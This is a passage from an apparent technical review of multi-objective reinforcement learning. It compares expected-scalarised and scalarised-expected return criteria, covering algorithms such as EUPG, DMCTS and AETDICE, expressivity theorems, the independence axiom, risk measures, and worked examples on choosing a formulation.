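This makes the actions from high-utility trials more likely. An ordinary policy gradient can leave out R_t⁻ because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. Here the earlier rewards determine how much utility the later ones add, so R_t⁻ has to stay inside u.

Without discounting, R_t⁻ + R_t⁺ is the return vector of the whole trial, so good and bad actions in the same trial get the same weight, and the method needs many trials to tell them apart. Reymond and colleagues followed EUPG in 2023 with an actor-critic method. Such methods reduce the noise from judging actions by whole trials by training a second model, the critic, to predict how well a trial will go from a given point. Under ESR, the critic has to predict either the expected utility, given the accrued return, or the distribution of future return vectors. The average future return is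 not enough. In the taxi lottery, for example, applying u to the average would give 5 instead of 0.

Hayes and colleagues use tree search, which plans each action by simulating the trials that could follow. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the environment picks the result. Each simulation has four stages:

1. The algorithm moves down the existing tree, preferring actions with a high average utility or few earlier visits.
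2. At a decision node with an untried action, it adds that action and one sampled result to the tree.
3. From there it acts at random until the trial ends.
4. It adds up the accrued return, the rewards along the tree and the rewards from the random stage, applies u to the total, and records this utility at every node it passed.

After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility. Each path through the tree is a different history, so the algorithm can distinguish accrued returns without listing them in advance.

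A second version, distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS), changes how the algorithm explores. It keeps usually about 100 running averages for each action and adds each new utility to each average with probability one half. The averages therefore vary most for actions with few visits. To choose an action during planning, the algorithm picks one of each action's averages at random and takes the action with the highest. The average picked for a rarely tried action is sometimes high, so the algorithm keeps testing such actions while they might still be best.

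In Fishwood, over trials of 13 steps, both tree searches did better than EUPG, and DMCTS did best. In a harder power-supply problem, an agent controls one generator for 24 hours while a storm makes wind power unpredictable. The average utilities, where closer to zero is better, were −1.54 × 10²¹ for DMCTS, −1.75 × 10²¹ for EUPG and −1.80 × 10²¹ for the simpler tree search. According to the abstract, both tree searches outperform the earlier state of the art. In the power-supply problem, however, the simpler one learned faster than EUPG but ended with a worse policy.

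The experiments also included C51, which learns the distribution of future returns. It did badly in Fishwood, mainly because Hayes and colleagues applied u to each step's reward. One step never yields both a fish and wood, so C51 received a utility of zero at every step. C51 was therefore optimising RSR, and its result is weak evidence about the value of learning return distributions.

Policy gradients and tree search with a limited number of simulations do not guarantee how close the result is to the best policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an approximation guarantee by discretising the accrued return. A simple version of the method rounds each reward to the nearest multiple of δ. Over T steps, the total on each objective is then wrong by at most Tδ/2. If u is the smaller of the returns, the same bound holds for the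 utility of every trial, so the best policy for the rounded problem has an expected utility within Tδ of the best achievable in the original problem.

With 50 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.1, the loss is at most 5 out of a possible 50. Each total can take 501 values, which gives about 251,000 combinations for two objectives but 30 trillion for five, so the method is practical only for a few objectives. The utility also must not be too steep. A logarithm, for example, can turn a small rounding error near zero into a very large error in utility.

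### One method for both criteria

AETDICE, Kim and colleagues' algorithm, combines the accrued return that ESR needs with the occupancy optimisation that SER needs. It uses their formula, which applies an inner function F to single trials and an outer function G to the averages, and it requires G to be concave.

To handle F, the algorithm puts the accrued return and the time step into the state and replaces the reward with

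F(R + r) − F(R),

the change in F caused by the latest reward r. Over a trial these changes add up to F of the whole return vector, apart from the constant F(0), which the algorithm includes in the first step's reward. If F is the smaller of two trip totals and the taxi has made three trips for group 1 and none for group 2, another trip for group 1 earns 0 and a trip for group 2 earns 1. The same choice of state underlies Peng, Tian and Fain's method, but there the agent gets the whole utility in one payment at the end. Spreading it over the trial makes it easier to learn which actions helped.

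When G is linear, the problem is now ordinary reinforcement learning with a larger state, and any standard algorithm can solve it. However, Vamplew and colleagues warn that a nonlinear utility may distort the effect of extra rewards that serve only to guide learning, and suggest treating these rewards as a separate objective.

When G is nonlinear, the expected scores are still linear in the occupancies of the larger state, so maximising G is a convex problem, as in SER. But the accrued return can take a continuous range of values, which makes the exact problem impractical even in small environments. AETDICE instead learns from a fixed dataset of past trials, without acting in the environment. The "DICE" in its name stands for distribution correction estimation, which means estimating how much more or less often the best policy would visit each situation than the dataset does. It works as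 follows:

1. For every step in the dataset, calculate the accrued return and the new reward.
2. Learn a weight for each scale of F, and a value for each augmented state (the original state together with the accrued return and the time step). The weights play the same role as the slopes of u in the policy gradient for SER.
3. For each recorded action, calculate an advantage e: the weighted reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one.
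4. Give the action a weight of max(0, 1 + e/β), and train a policy to imitate the dataset with these weights.

The number β controls how strongly the method penalises departures from the dataset. The algorithm treats the vector of average scores as a separate variable, so it never applies G to the average of a small sample, which would introduce bias.

The method needs more from its data than ordinary offline learning does, because its theory requires the dataset to include every action in every reachable combination of state, accrued return and time step. If every recorded taxi shift serves only one group, the data don't show what happens when a taxi that has served group 1 three times switches to group 2. Kim and colleagues therefore built their taxi dataset by switching between policies for the two groups within each episode. They acknowledge that the requirement gets harder to meet with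 more objectives. Good results also needed very small values of β, down to 10⁻¹⁰ in the range they searched, because a dataset made for many different preferences may contain little behaviour that suits the new one. Someone who cannot try out the policies would need another way to choose β.

In the taxi task, one policy was trained for each criterion and another for a compromise, with the nonlinearity divided equally between F and G. The scores are on a logarithmic scale.

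| Policy trained for | ESR score | SER score |
|---|---|---|
| ESR | 1.197 | 1.130 |
| Compromise | 0.193 | 1.748 |
| SER | 0.110 | 1.804 |

A policy trained for either criterion scores worse under the other than one trained for that criterion. The compromise technically falls between the two, but it keeps nearly all of the SER score and loses most of the advantage under ESR.

For ESR alone, the natural comparison is ESR-IQL, in which Kim and colleagues apply implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, to the same augmented state and rewards. The tasks are a maze with two or three goals and simulated robots that walk or run. "Efficiency" is a ratio of forward movement to energy use, with equal emphasis on both.

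| Task | AETDICE trained for ESR | ESR-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, two goals | 6.67 | 6.56 |
| Maze, three goals | 6.79 | 7.20 |
| Four-legged robot, convex utility | 1,067 | 1,251 |
| Two-legged walker, efficiency | 4.43 | 4.14 |
| Running robot, efficiency | 45.8 | 22.0 |

Neither method is consistently better, and the difference for the walker is well within the variation between runs. A designer who needs only ESR can therefore start with the simpler algorithm.

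AETDICE has a clearer advantage when G is nonlinear. In the two-goal maze, its SER version scored 9.74, while the best weighted sum of the objectives scored 4.53. With three goals, the gap was smaller, 12.81 to 12.27. This may be because the three goals had equal rewards. An equally weighted sum could then make several directions almost equally good, and a policy that mixes them happens to do well under SER.

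The four-legged robot shows the effect of making both functions nonlinear. Its two objectives are movement in perpendicular directions. A convex F rewards going far in one direction within a trial, while a logarithmic G rewards balance between the two average scores. The AETDICE policy went one way in 67% of trials and the other way in 33%. Trained on data from expert policies, it scored 13.69, and the best alternative scored 13.05. Because G is a sum of logarithms, the product of AETDICE's two average scores was almost twice as large. For the two-legged walker, with data from weaker policies, AETDICE scored 14.37 and the best alternative scored 14.01. With expert data, the scores were 13.87 and 13.78, a lead too small to be meaningful given AETDICE's standard deviation of 0.78.

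One result suggests that AETDICE can miss good policies even for its own objective. When the efficiency measure gave most weight to saving energy, the walker often fell over, which ends the trial early and so uses little energy. Kim and colleagues call this over-optimisation, and they prevented it by adding a second utility for staying upright. But the policy trained with both utilities also scored higher on efficiency, at 0.330 against 0.107 for the policy trained on efficiency alone, so falling over was not the most efficient behaviour by that measure. The shape of F should not cause such an error, because the new rewards make the expected score linear in the occupancies. Gaps in the data or errors in the neural networks are more likely causes.

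## What each formulation can and cannot express

An algorithm can pursue only the goals that its objective can express. A designer may want to rank completed runs by how well they went, or to rank policies before chance determines how any run turns out. The single-trial objective scores each run and ranks policies by their average score. The expected-occupancy objective ranks policies directly.

With the same utility F, a policy that is certain to produce the state distribution d scores F(d) under both objectives. The scores can differ only when the state distribution varies from run to run. In the two-visit example, each run scores 1 bit under both objectives, but a policy that chooses between the runs by coin flip scores more than 1 bit only under the expected-occupancy objective.

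### Rewriting one form as the other

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal, including ESR and SER. In this comparison, one way is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. By this standard, SER is strictly more expressive than ESR if there are finitely many states and actions and the policies are stationary.

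This seems to contradict the three-visit example, where the coin-flip policy and the other-side policy have the same expected occupancy but different single-trial scores. The proof shows why it doesn't. Start with any function that scores whole runs, and build a utility of expected returns that ranks policies the same way:

1. Give each transition its own reward, which pays 1 when the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, and 0 otherwise. The expected returns are then the expected discounted transition counts, m(s,a,s′).
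2. Add up the counts to get m(s,a) for each action and m(s) for each state. A stationary policy takes action a in state s with probability m(s,a)/m(s), so the counts reveal the policy in every state it visits.
3. The policy and the environment together fix the probability of every run, and therefore the average score. Let the utility of the counts be that average.

(The published proof compares two actions by how often they lead to the same next state, which fails if they never do. Adding up over next states, as in step 2, avoids the problem.)

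Step 2 works only for stationary policies. In the three-visit example, all stationary policies have the same single-trial score, so a constant function of the occupancy reproduces their ranking. The other-side policy uses memory, so the theorem does not cover it. When this policy is included, no function of the occupancy can reproduce the single-trial ranking.

Letting the policy depend on the time step is enough to cause the same failure. In the infinite-horizon version of the example that Santos and colleagues studied, alternating between the sides has a lower single-trial cost than any stationary policy, even though some stationary policy has the same discounted occupancy. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results, including this one, do not hold for policies that depend on history.

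The theorem also allows a different utility for each environment, but this matters less than it might seem. Suppose each trial has three visits, starting in a hall where the agent chooses between two doors. The first door leads to L or R with equal chance. For the last visit, the agent stays where it is in one environment and crosses to the opposite side in the other. The second door leads to C in both environments, followed by C again or D with equal chance.

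| Door | Average entropy if the agent stays | Average entropy if the agent crosses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.918 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Second | 1.252 bits | 1.252 bits |

The better door differs between the two environments, although each door produces the same expected share of time in every state in both. A utility of state shares would therefore have to change with the environment, but a utility of transition counts would not, because moving from L to L and moving from L to R are different transitions. In endless discounted runs, the transition counts determine the environment's transition and starting probabilities as well as the policy, so one utility can work for every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. The theorem is true because it is restricted to stationary policies. The utility has to be tailored to the environment only when it is computed from less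 information than the transitions provide.

Rewriting a goal this way is seldom practical. An environment with ten states and four actions needs 400 rewards, and the resulting utility may not be concave, so convex optimisation may not apply. The rewriting also doesn't make a hard problem easy. Mutti and colleagues say that finding the best policy for a single trial is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This can be confirmed with the case where moves are deterministic and a trial has as many visits as there are states. A run then reaches the maximum entropy exactly when it visits every state once, and finding such a route is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard. A stationary policy can follow such a route because the route leaves each state at most once, so the problem remains hard even in the theorem's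 setting.

SER can express goals that ESR cannot. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants a particular run to occur with probability at least one half and does not care how far the probability exceeds that. If there are only two possible runs, a policy's average score under ESR is a linear function of p, the probability of the desired run. If p = 1 scores higher than p = 0, it also scores higher than p = 0.5, although the designer considers 0.5 and 1 equally good.

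When policies can use memory, neither formulation can express everything the other can. The single-trial objective can distinguish the coin flip from the other-side policy, and the expected-occupancy objective can rank a coin flip above both of its outcomes. A function of the whole probability distribution over runs could do both, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that such general objectives are intractable.

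Neither an ordinary count of visits nor the return vector records the order of events, so both are the same for LMR and RML. A discounted return can, in principle, encode the whole run. Suppose an environment has nine possible transitions, numbered 0 to 8, the reward for each transition is its number, and γ = 0.1. A run that begins with transitions 3, 0 and 7 has a return that begins 3.07. The digits list every transition in order, so a nonlinear function of the return can give any run any score. Subramani and colleagues use a code of this kind to prove that ESR with a single reward is as expressive as an arbitrary function of runs. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, as they acknowledge, and uses a discount factor smaller than one divided by the number of transitions, far below the usual 0.9 or more.

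### What a single reward leaves out

An ordinary reward depends only on the latest step. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked when such a reward can replace a more complicated goal. They require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does, not just to share its best policy. The weaker requirement would be trivial, because every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward. It would also be little use, because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best policy and so have to compare imperfect ones.

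Their first theorem concerns goals defined on the expected returns of several rewards, as in SER. If any single reward ranks policies as such a goal does in the same environment, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single reward therefore cannot express a goal that no weighted sum can express. For example, a taxi company that wants to maximise the smaller of two groups' expected trips cannot use a single reward, unless one group's expected trips are no higher than the other's under every policy. A single reward also cannot express strict priorities between rewards, except in degenerate cases, or goals that maximise one expected return subject to a minimum on another.

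Skalse and Abate offer the intuition that the best choice under the max-min goal may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. That describes ESR, but their definition uses expected returns, so the agent never needs memory if it may randomise. A better intuition is that the max-min goal may require a random policy, whereas an ordinary reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

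Their second theorem shows that if two rewards rank all conceivable endless runs in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no reward on the original states can turn a return G into log G, or into any other curved increasing function of G. A designer who prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 11 cannot build that risk aversion into the reward this way.

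Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but the digit code shows that it cannot simply be dropped. For example, with γ = 0.1, three possible steps could have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under one scheme and 0, 1 and 5 under another. Under both schemes, the first step at which two runs differ decides which return is higher, so both rank the runs in the same order. But the return under one scheme is not a straight-line function of the return under the other.

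The theorem also covers sequences that a particular environment may never produce. Skalse and Abate point out that if each state can be reached by only one history, a reward can reproduce any function of the return. They object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not carry over to another one. Adding the accrued return to the state achieves the same result more systematically but makes the state larger.

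A goal can be inexpressible as a reward without requiring memory. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lepel and Barakat (2024), cites a result of Bäuerle and Rieder on increasing utilities of the total reward. In trials of fixed length, an optimal policy that needs only the state and time step is guaranteed for exactly two kinds of utility, straight lines and exponentials. For the exponential utility −e^(−cx), we have

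−e^(−c(past + future)) = e^(−c·past) × (−e^(−c·future)).

Earlier rewards multiply the score of every option by the same positive number, so they do not change which option is best.

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. They prove that each environment has a suitable reward, but that no single reward works in all environments, except where the dependence on the environment makes no difference. State distributions have the same limitation because they only record where the agent went. A designer would have to list separately the states from which it could not have come back.

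### The independence axiom

Since the two forms disagree only about gambles, the choice between them is partly a question about rational preferences over gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. Suppose there are finitely many possible runs, and a designer ranks all lotteries over them. The ranking comes from averaging some score of the runs if and only if it meets these conditions:

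- the designer can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are consistent (if P is at least as good as Q, and Q as S, then P is at least as good as S);
- preferences are continuous, so if P is better than Q and Q better than S, some mixtures of P and S are better than Q and others are worse;
- preferences are independent of shared parts, so P is better than Q exactly when a mixture of P and S is better than the same mixture of Q and S.

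The single-trial objective meets the third condition, independence, because the shared part S adds the same amount to both averages. A nonlinear utility of the average can violate independence. In the two-visit example, going left and going right both score 1 bit. Replacing half of each lottery with "go left" leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into a coin flip between left and right. Independence requires the two to tie again, but the expected-occupancy objective scores the coin flip higher.

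Subramani and colleagues observe that any ranking of lotteries that a score of runs cannot express violates continuity or independence. A reader who accepts both axioms as requirements of reason may therefore doubt that SER's extra expressive power is worth having. The axioms give a score for each whole run, but splitting that score into ordinary rewards for single steps takes a further axiom. Researchers have proposed several such axioms since 2019, all of which allow the discount factor to vary from step to step.

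The usual defence of independence is that only one outcome will happen. If it comes from the shared part, the choice between P and Q made no difference, and if it doesn't, the shared part is irrelevant. How convincing this is depends on whether the chances themselves can matter.

### One good and two people

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ann and Ben, with equal need and equal prospects. Many people think tossing a coin is better than giving the dose to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond used a choice like this in 1967 to argue against applying independence to social decisions. His reason was that the coin gives both people a fair chance.

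A concave utility of the average can express this preference. One example is √a + √b, where a and b are Ann's and Ben's chances of getting the dose. The table compares this with the average utility of the individual outcomes. In each outcome, one of a and b is 1 and the other is 0.

| Plan | Chances (Ann, Ben) | Utility of the chances | Average utility of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
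| Toss a coin | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| Toss a coin, and toss again if Ann wins | 1/4, 3/4 | 1.366 | 1 |

John Harsanyi defended independence for social choices as well as individual ones. Skalse and Abate compare his 1955 theorem with their own first result. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences follow expected utility and that the group's do too, which requires independence. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person has the same expected utility under both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the dose to Ann.

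SER ranks two lotteries equally whenever each group has the same expectation in both, but it violates independence. ESR satisfies independence but violates the condition on equal expectations. With the minimum as utility, for example, the taxi lottery over (10, 0) and (0, 10) and the matched lottery over (0, 0) and (10, 10) both give each group an average of five trips. SER ranks them equally, while ESR prefers the matched lottery. A designer who wants both conditions must use a linear utility. Someone concerned with fair chances has reason to give up independence, and someone concerned with equal outcomes has reason to give up the condition on equal expectations.

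The strongest practical objection to giving up independence is that it can make a planner dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its later preferences overturn its own earlier plan. Suppose Ann wins the toss. If the hospital then applies the same utility to its remaining choices, giving her the dose scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.414. The hospital would keep tossing, even paying for each new toss, and never treat anyone.

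Mark Machina replied in 1989 that this argument assumes its conclusion, because it treats past chances as irrelevant, which is what someone who rejects independence denies. In his view, Ben's chance still counts after he loses. In the table, the hospital can score the whole plan instead of what remains of it. Tossing again only when Ann wins lowers the score from 1.414 to 1.366, because it makes the chances unequal. Tossing again whoever wins leaves the chances at one half each and gains nothing, so a hospital that keeps scoring the whole plan would not pay for another toss and would give the dose to the winner of the first.

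This removes the inconsistency, but the agent must consider events that did not happen. Two hospitals, each with one dose and the same two patients, may have to act differently because their coins were different. Critics of Machina's position find this hard to justify, while its defenders see it as part of giving someone a chance.

Expected utility can also accommodate the coin. The designer can treat "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the dose outright" as different outcomes and give the first a higher score. The preference then satisfies independence and fits the single-trial form. But the run has to record the toss. If the agent randomises internally, its runs contain only the dose going to Ann or to Ben, and no score of runs can distinguish a fair policy from one that always favours Ann. The score also has to depend on whether the agent obeys the coin, or the agent could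 toss it and ignore the result.

### Risk measures outside both forms

Several common goals are neither an average score of runs nor a utility of the expected occupancy. The simplest is the variance of the total reward X, which equals E[X²] − (E[X])². The second term squares an average, so variance is not an average score of runs and therefore not a single-trial objective. The expected occupancy does not determine variance either. In the three-visit example, the coin flip and the other-side policy have the same expected occupancy, but if each visit to L gives a reward of 1, the variance is 0.5 for the coin flip and zero for the other-side policy.

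Both terms do depend on averages of per-trial scores, so variance fits the two-layer formula of Kim and colleagues, with X and X² as the inner scores. Their algorithm still can't optimise the mean minus λ times the variance directly, because the outer function contains +λ(E[X])², which is convex. The designer can avoid this by introducing a target c. Since the variance is the lowest possible average of (X − c)²,

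E[X] − λ Var(X) = max over c of E[X − λ(X − c)²].

For a fixed c, the right side is a single-trial objective, so the designer can solve it for each c and keep the best result. A separate drawback of variance is that it penalises returns above the mean as well as those below it. With λ = 1, an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 5 − 25 = −20, which is worse than the score of 0 for a certain return of 0, even though the gamble never returns less.

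Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of outcomes, has the same structure. It is the highest value of η − E[max(η − X, 0)] / α over all thresholds η, and η is the extra parameter. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount, while the second term subtracts P(X < η)/α times that amount. The value of the formula therefore rises until a share α of the outcomes lies below η. At that point, the formula subtracts the average shortfall of those outcomes from η, which leaves their average.

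Suppose an agent first draws 0 or 10 with equal probability. It then either takes a guaranteed 4 or gambles on 0 or 10, again with equal probability. The designer wants to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes. After drawing 10 the agent takes the 4, so only its choice after drawing 0 is left to decide.

| Choice after drawing 0 | Possible totals | Score at η = 4 | Score at η = 10 | Average of the worst half |
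|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 4 | 4, 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 0, 10, 14 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

At η = 4 the agent should take the 4, and at η = 10 it should gamble. The threshold of 10 gives the higher score, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent draws 0 and then recalculates CVaR from there, gambling gives 0 in the worst half and taking the 4 gives 4. The agent therefore changes its plan, as the hospital does after the toss. Keeping the extra parameter fixed at η = 10 preserves the original plan, because the average shortfall is then 5 if the agent gambles and 6 if it takes the 4.

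Variance penalties and CVaR never favour choosing at random between two policies over using the better one. Both can be written as the maximum of an expected score over a parameter. For each parameter value, the random mixture's score is a weighted average of the two policies' scores, so its maximum cannot exceed the better policy's. A concave utility of the expected occupancy can favour a mixture because it is the minimum of many linear scores, one for each tangent plane. A mixture can score moderately on all of them even when each policy alone scores badly on one.

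Cumulative prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose, departs further from expected utility. It measures gains and losses from a reference point and usually gives losses more weight, commonly 2.25 times as much. It also distorts probabilities with a function w, typically so that rare events count for more than their true probability. For a total reward X with no losses, the value is

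∫ w(P(u(X) > z)) dz, for z from 0 upwards,

where u is the utility of gains. With w(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected utility. CVaR is also a special case when no total is negative. In that case u(x) = x, and w(p) is zero up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

Lepel and Barakat show that the best policy under cumulative prospect theory may have to randomise, even if u is a straight line. For example, let w(p) = √p and u(x) = x, and let the agent choose between a certain 2 and a one-in-four chance of 4. The certain option scores 2. The gamble scores 4 × √(1/4), which is also 2. An agent that takes the gamble a third of the time gets at least 2 with probability 3/4 and gets 4 with probability 1/12, so it scores

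2√(3/4) + 2√(1/12) ≈ 2.31.

The distortion exaggerates the small chance of 4, while the chance of at least 2 stays high.

For all these risk measures, the agent needs to know only the state, the time step and the reward collected so far. Lepel and Barakat prove this for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the total reward. Their proof constructs a policy that copies the original one, as in the argument for memoryless policies, but matches it at each combination of state, time step and reward collected so far.

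A goal can also need several formulations at once. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances, over months of 30 days. Harm rises steeply at a daily dose of about 25 and at a monthly dose of about 400. Ignoring random variation, the most toxic task exposes the most skilled worker to 17.5 a day and would expose the other two to 28 and 56. Always assigning it to the most skilled worker keeps everyone below the daily level but puts that worker above the monthly level, at 525. Sharing the task lowers that worker's monthly dose but puts someone else above the daily level. The daily harm calls for a utility applied to each step's reward, the monthly harm for ESR, and harm from long-term average exposure for SER. Mertens and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not cover such goals because they apply the utility on only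 one timescale.

### When a best policy exists

If trials have a fixed length and there are finitely many states and actions, the single-trial objective has a best policy for any finite-valued utility, even one with sudden jumps. Ranking every pair of policies does not guarantee this in general. It holds here because for any policy, some deterministic policy with memory does at least as well, and there are only finitely many such deterministic policies.

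The expected-occupancy objective allows infinitely many random policies. A best policy still exists if F is continuous, because the achievable occupancies form a closed and bounded set. If F has jumps, a best policy may not exist. Suppose that in the two-visit example the designer wants as much time as possible in L, as long as the agent goes right with some positive probability p. Let the score be 1 − p when p is above zero, and 0 when p is zero. Halving any positive p raises the score, but p = 0 gives the lowest score, so no choice of p is best. If p must be at least 1%, the best choice is exactly 1%, because the minimum itself is allowed. For the same reason, the rule in Space Traders that at least 88% of trips must succeed does not prevent a best policy from existing.

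When runs never end, even the single-trial objective may have no best policy. Subramani and colleagues use an environment where the agent can stay in one state or move permanently to another. An agent that never leaves spends all its time in the first state, but if it leaves with probability one in a million at each step, its long-run share of time there is zero. Long-run averages can therefore jump when the policy changes slightly, while discounted returns change smoothly.

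Suppose a run scores 1 − γⁿ if the agent leaves after n steps and 0 if it never leaves. Leaving one step later always improves the score, but never leaving scores 0, so no policy is optimal. With a deadline, the optimal policy is to leave at the last permitted step.

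## Which formulation a goal calls for

The usual advice is to choose between ESR and SER based on how often the policy will run. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, which cites the 2013 survey by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, recommends SER when the user's utility comes from many executions of a policy and ESR when it comes from one. For example, a patient who can choose a treatment only once needs ESR.

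Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients with one policy and must choose between the two treatments in Röpke and colleagues' example. The risky treatment scores higher under SER, even though every patient who receives it gets either no effectiveness or no comfort and so has a utility of zero. The hospital needs ESR because, although the policy is run many times, each patient experiences the result of only one run, and one patient's comfort does not help another.

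Ding and colleagues also assign treatment planning to ESR, because each patient cares about their own outcome, not the overall average. Vamplew and colleagues similarly advise using ESR when the outcome of each episode matters and SER when the average over episodes matters. This criterion works better than counting executions, but it doesn't tell a designer how to find out which of these matters.

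### Whether one run can make up for another

The choice between SER and ESR depends on whether a surplus in one run makes up for a shortfall in another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the example of someone who commutes to work every day under one of two kinds of employer. The policy runs many times in either case. If the employer is flexible, early days compensate for late ones, and the guide recommends SER. If the employer fines every late arrival, coming early on Tuesday does not cancel Monday's fine, and the guide recommends ESR.

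A designer can check which formulation fits by comparing two sets of runs with the same total. For example, the taxi company could give its two groups of passengers (10, 0) trips in one shift and (0, 10) in another, or (5, 5) in both. If the company is indifferent between these options, one shift can compensate for another, and it should average the shifts before applying the utility function. If it prefers the balanced shifts, it should score each shift separately.

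This question concerns raw outcomes such as trips, doses or minutes. ESR still averages utilities over runs, so a benefit to many patients can outweigh a serious harm to a few. If a treatment has a utility of 1 for 99% of patients and −50 for the rest, its average utility is 0.49, so it scores higher under ESR than a treatment with a certain utility of 0.4. A hospital that refuses this trade-off also needs a risk measure or a limit on harm. ESR also doesn't guarantee that the commuter with the strict employer is always on time, although the guide implies that it does. If a fine lowers utility by 50 and leaving early enough to avoid all fines lowers it by 1 a day, leaving later is acceptable under ESR as long as the risk of being late is no more than 2%.

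### How many runs, and how independent

If runs do compensate for each other, the choice also depends on how many of them count together. For a power plant under pollution rules, Hayes and colleagues recommend ESR if the city fines the plant for each day its pollution exceeds a certain level, and SER if the rules limit only the total for the year. But SER describes the average over unlimited days, while the yearly limit covers only 365.

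Suppose a plant's daily emissions average 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 30, the days are independent, and the yearly cap is 36,500 tonnes. The plant meets the cap on average, so it satisfies SER, but its yearly total has a standard deviation of 30 × √365 ≈ 573 tonnes and exceeds the cap in about half of all years. To stay under the cap in 99% of years, the plant must average 96.3 tonnes a day, which leaves a margin of about 1,330 tonnes a year. This is an n-trial goal with n = 365. An operator who watches the running total needs a smaller margin, because they can reduce output in December after high emissions in autumn.

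The name of the criterion also depends on what the designer calls a trial. If a trial is a year instead of a day, the yearly cap becomes a single-trial goal, even though the plant has not changed. Which outcomes compensate for each other stays the same under either definition.

A large number of runs brings the pooled result close to the expectation only if the runs are sufficiently independent. Let C be the covariance matrix of the outcomes of one run, and suppose that the correlation between any two runs is ρ. The covariance of the average over n runs is then

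C × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0 this is C/n, as in the earlier gap formula. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand runs reduce the covariance only to 0.2008 × C, about as much as five independent runs would. A thousand taxis working in the same city on the same rainy day may be correlated in this way, so SER can considerably overestimate their combined performance.

The designer can introduce such a correlation by accident. If a company draws one component of Hazan and colleagues' mixture and installs it in every taxi, instead of drawing again for each trial, all the taxis specialise in the same way. Adding more taxis then brings the pooled result closer to that component's occupancy, not the mixture's.

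### Exploring, imitating, trading and sharing

Exploration can require either formulation. When a hundred robots send their observations to one dataset, it does not matter if one robot misses a room that another visits. The designer should pool the visits before scoring coverage, and if the robots are independent, the expected occupancy will usually approximate the pooled visits well. A rescue robot that searches a burning building once gets no help from other runs, so it needs the single-trial objective.

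Mutti and colleagues give two reasons for pooling a few dozen trials even when feedback is available after each one. The feedback varies less, and the designer updates the policy less often. Both reasons concern training, and they don't require the rescue robot's designer to change the goal, because averaging the separate scores of a few dozen runs also reduces noise and allows equally infrequent updates.

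For imitation, the right formulation depends on the demonstrator as well as the agent. Mutti and colleagues argue for the single-trial objective because a physical robot gets only a few runs. This is reasonable if the target distribution d_E comes from one demonstration, or if the demonstrator divides the time in the same way in every run. But suppose the demonstrator spends each run entirely in the left room or entirely in the right room, with equal probability, so that d_E is one half for each room. A robot that copies this behaviour exactly has a squared distance of 0.5 from d_E in every run, the largest possible with two rooms, while a robot that splits every run evenly between the rooms, which the demonstrator never does, has a distance of zero.

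The expected-occupancy objective gives both robots a perfect score, so it does not identify the faithful copy either. A designer who wants the copy has to compare each robot's distribution over whole runs with the demonstrator's, for example by recording which room the demonstrator chose at the start and matching the behaviour that followed.

Mutti and colleagues also use trading to argue for scoring a single trial, because a trader cannot reset the market and try again. But a firm that trades its own money in fifty markets can offset a loss in one with a gain in another, so it should pool the results and account for markets often falling together. If it manages fifty accounts for fifty clients, each client bears the result of one account, so the firm should score each account separately.

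Gains over time can compensate for losses only while the trader still has money. Suppose an account grows by 10% on 99 days out of 100 and loses everything on the other day. The average return is 8.9% a day, but the chance that the account survives 250 trading days is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. Treating each day as a separate trial and averaging the returns would hide this risk, because no later gain can restore an empty account.

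Mertens and colleagues use a video-editing company as an example of SER. Its servers process large numbers of videos each day, and the company cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay. Power consumption passes the compensation test, since a cheap hour offsets an expensive one on the bill, but delay may not. Suppose the servers can process 100 jobs a minute and receive 160 in half of the minutes and none in the others. The average load is 80, which is within capacity, but 60 jobs are left over in every busy minute. If customers can wait for their videos, a queue can hold these jobs until the idle minutes, much as a battery stores a solar farm's surplus power, so the average matters. If the jobs are live video calls, they can't wait for spare capacity a minute later, and the company has to apply the utility at every step.

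When the goal is fairness between groups, the choice depends partly on whether each group contains the same people from one run to the next. If two districts share a yearly road budget, a year that favours one can compensate the same people for a year that favoured the other. If the groups consist of different people each day, such as passengers who need to reach a hospital, better service tomorrow does not help those who waited today. Giving each person a fair chance is a separate reason to score averages.

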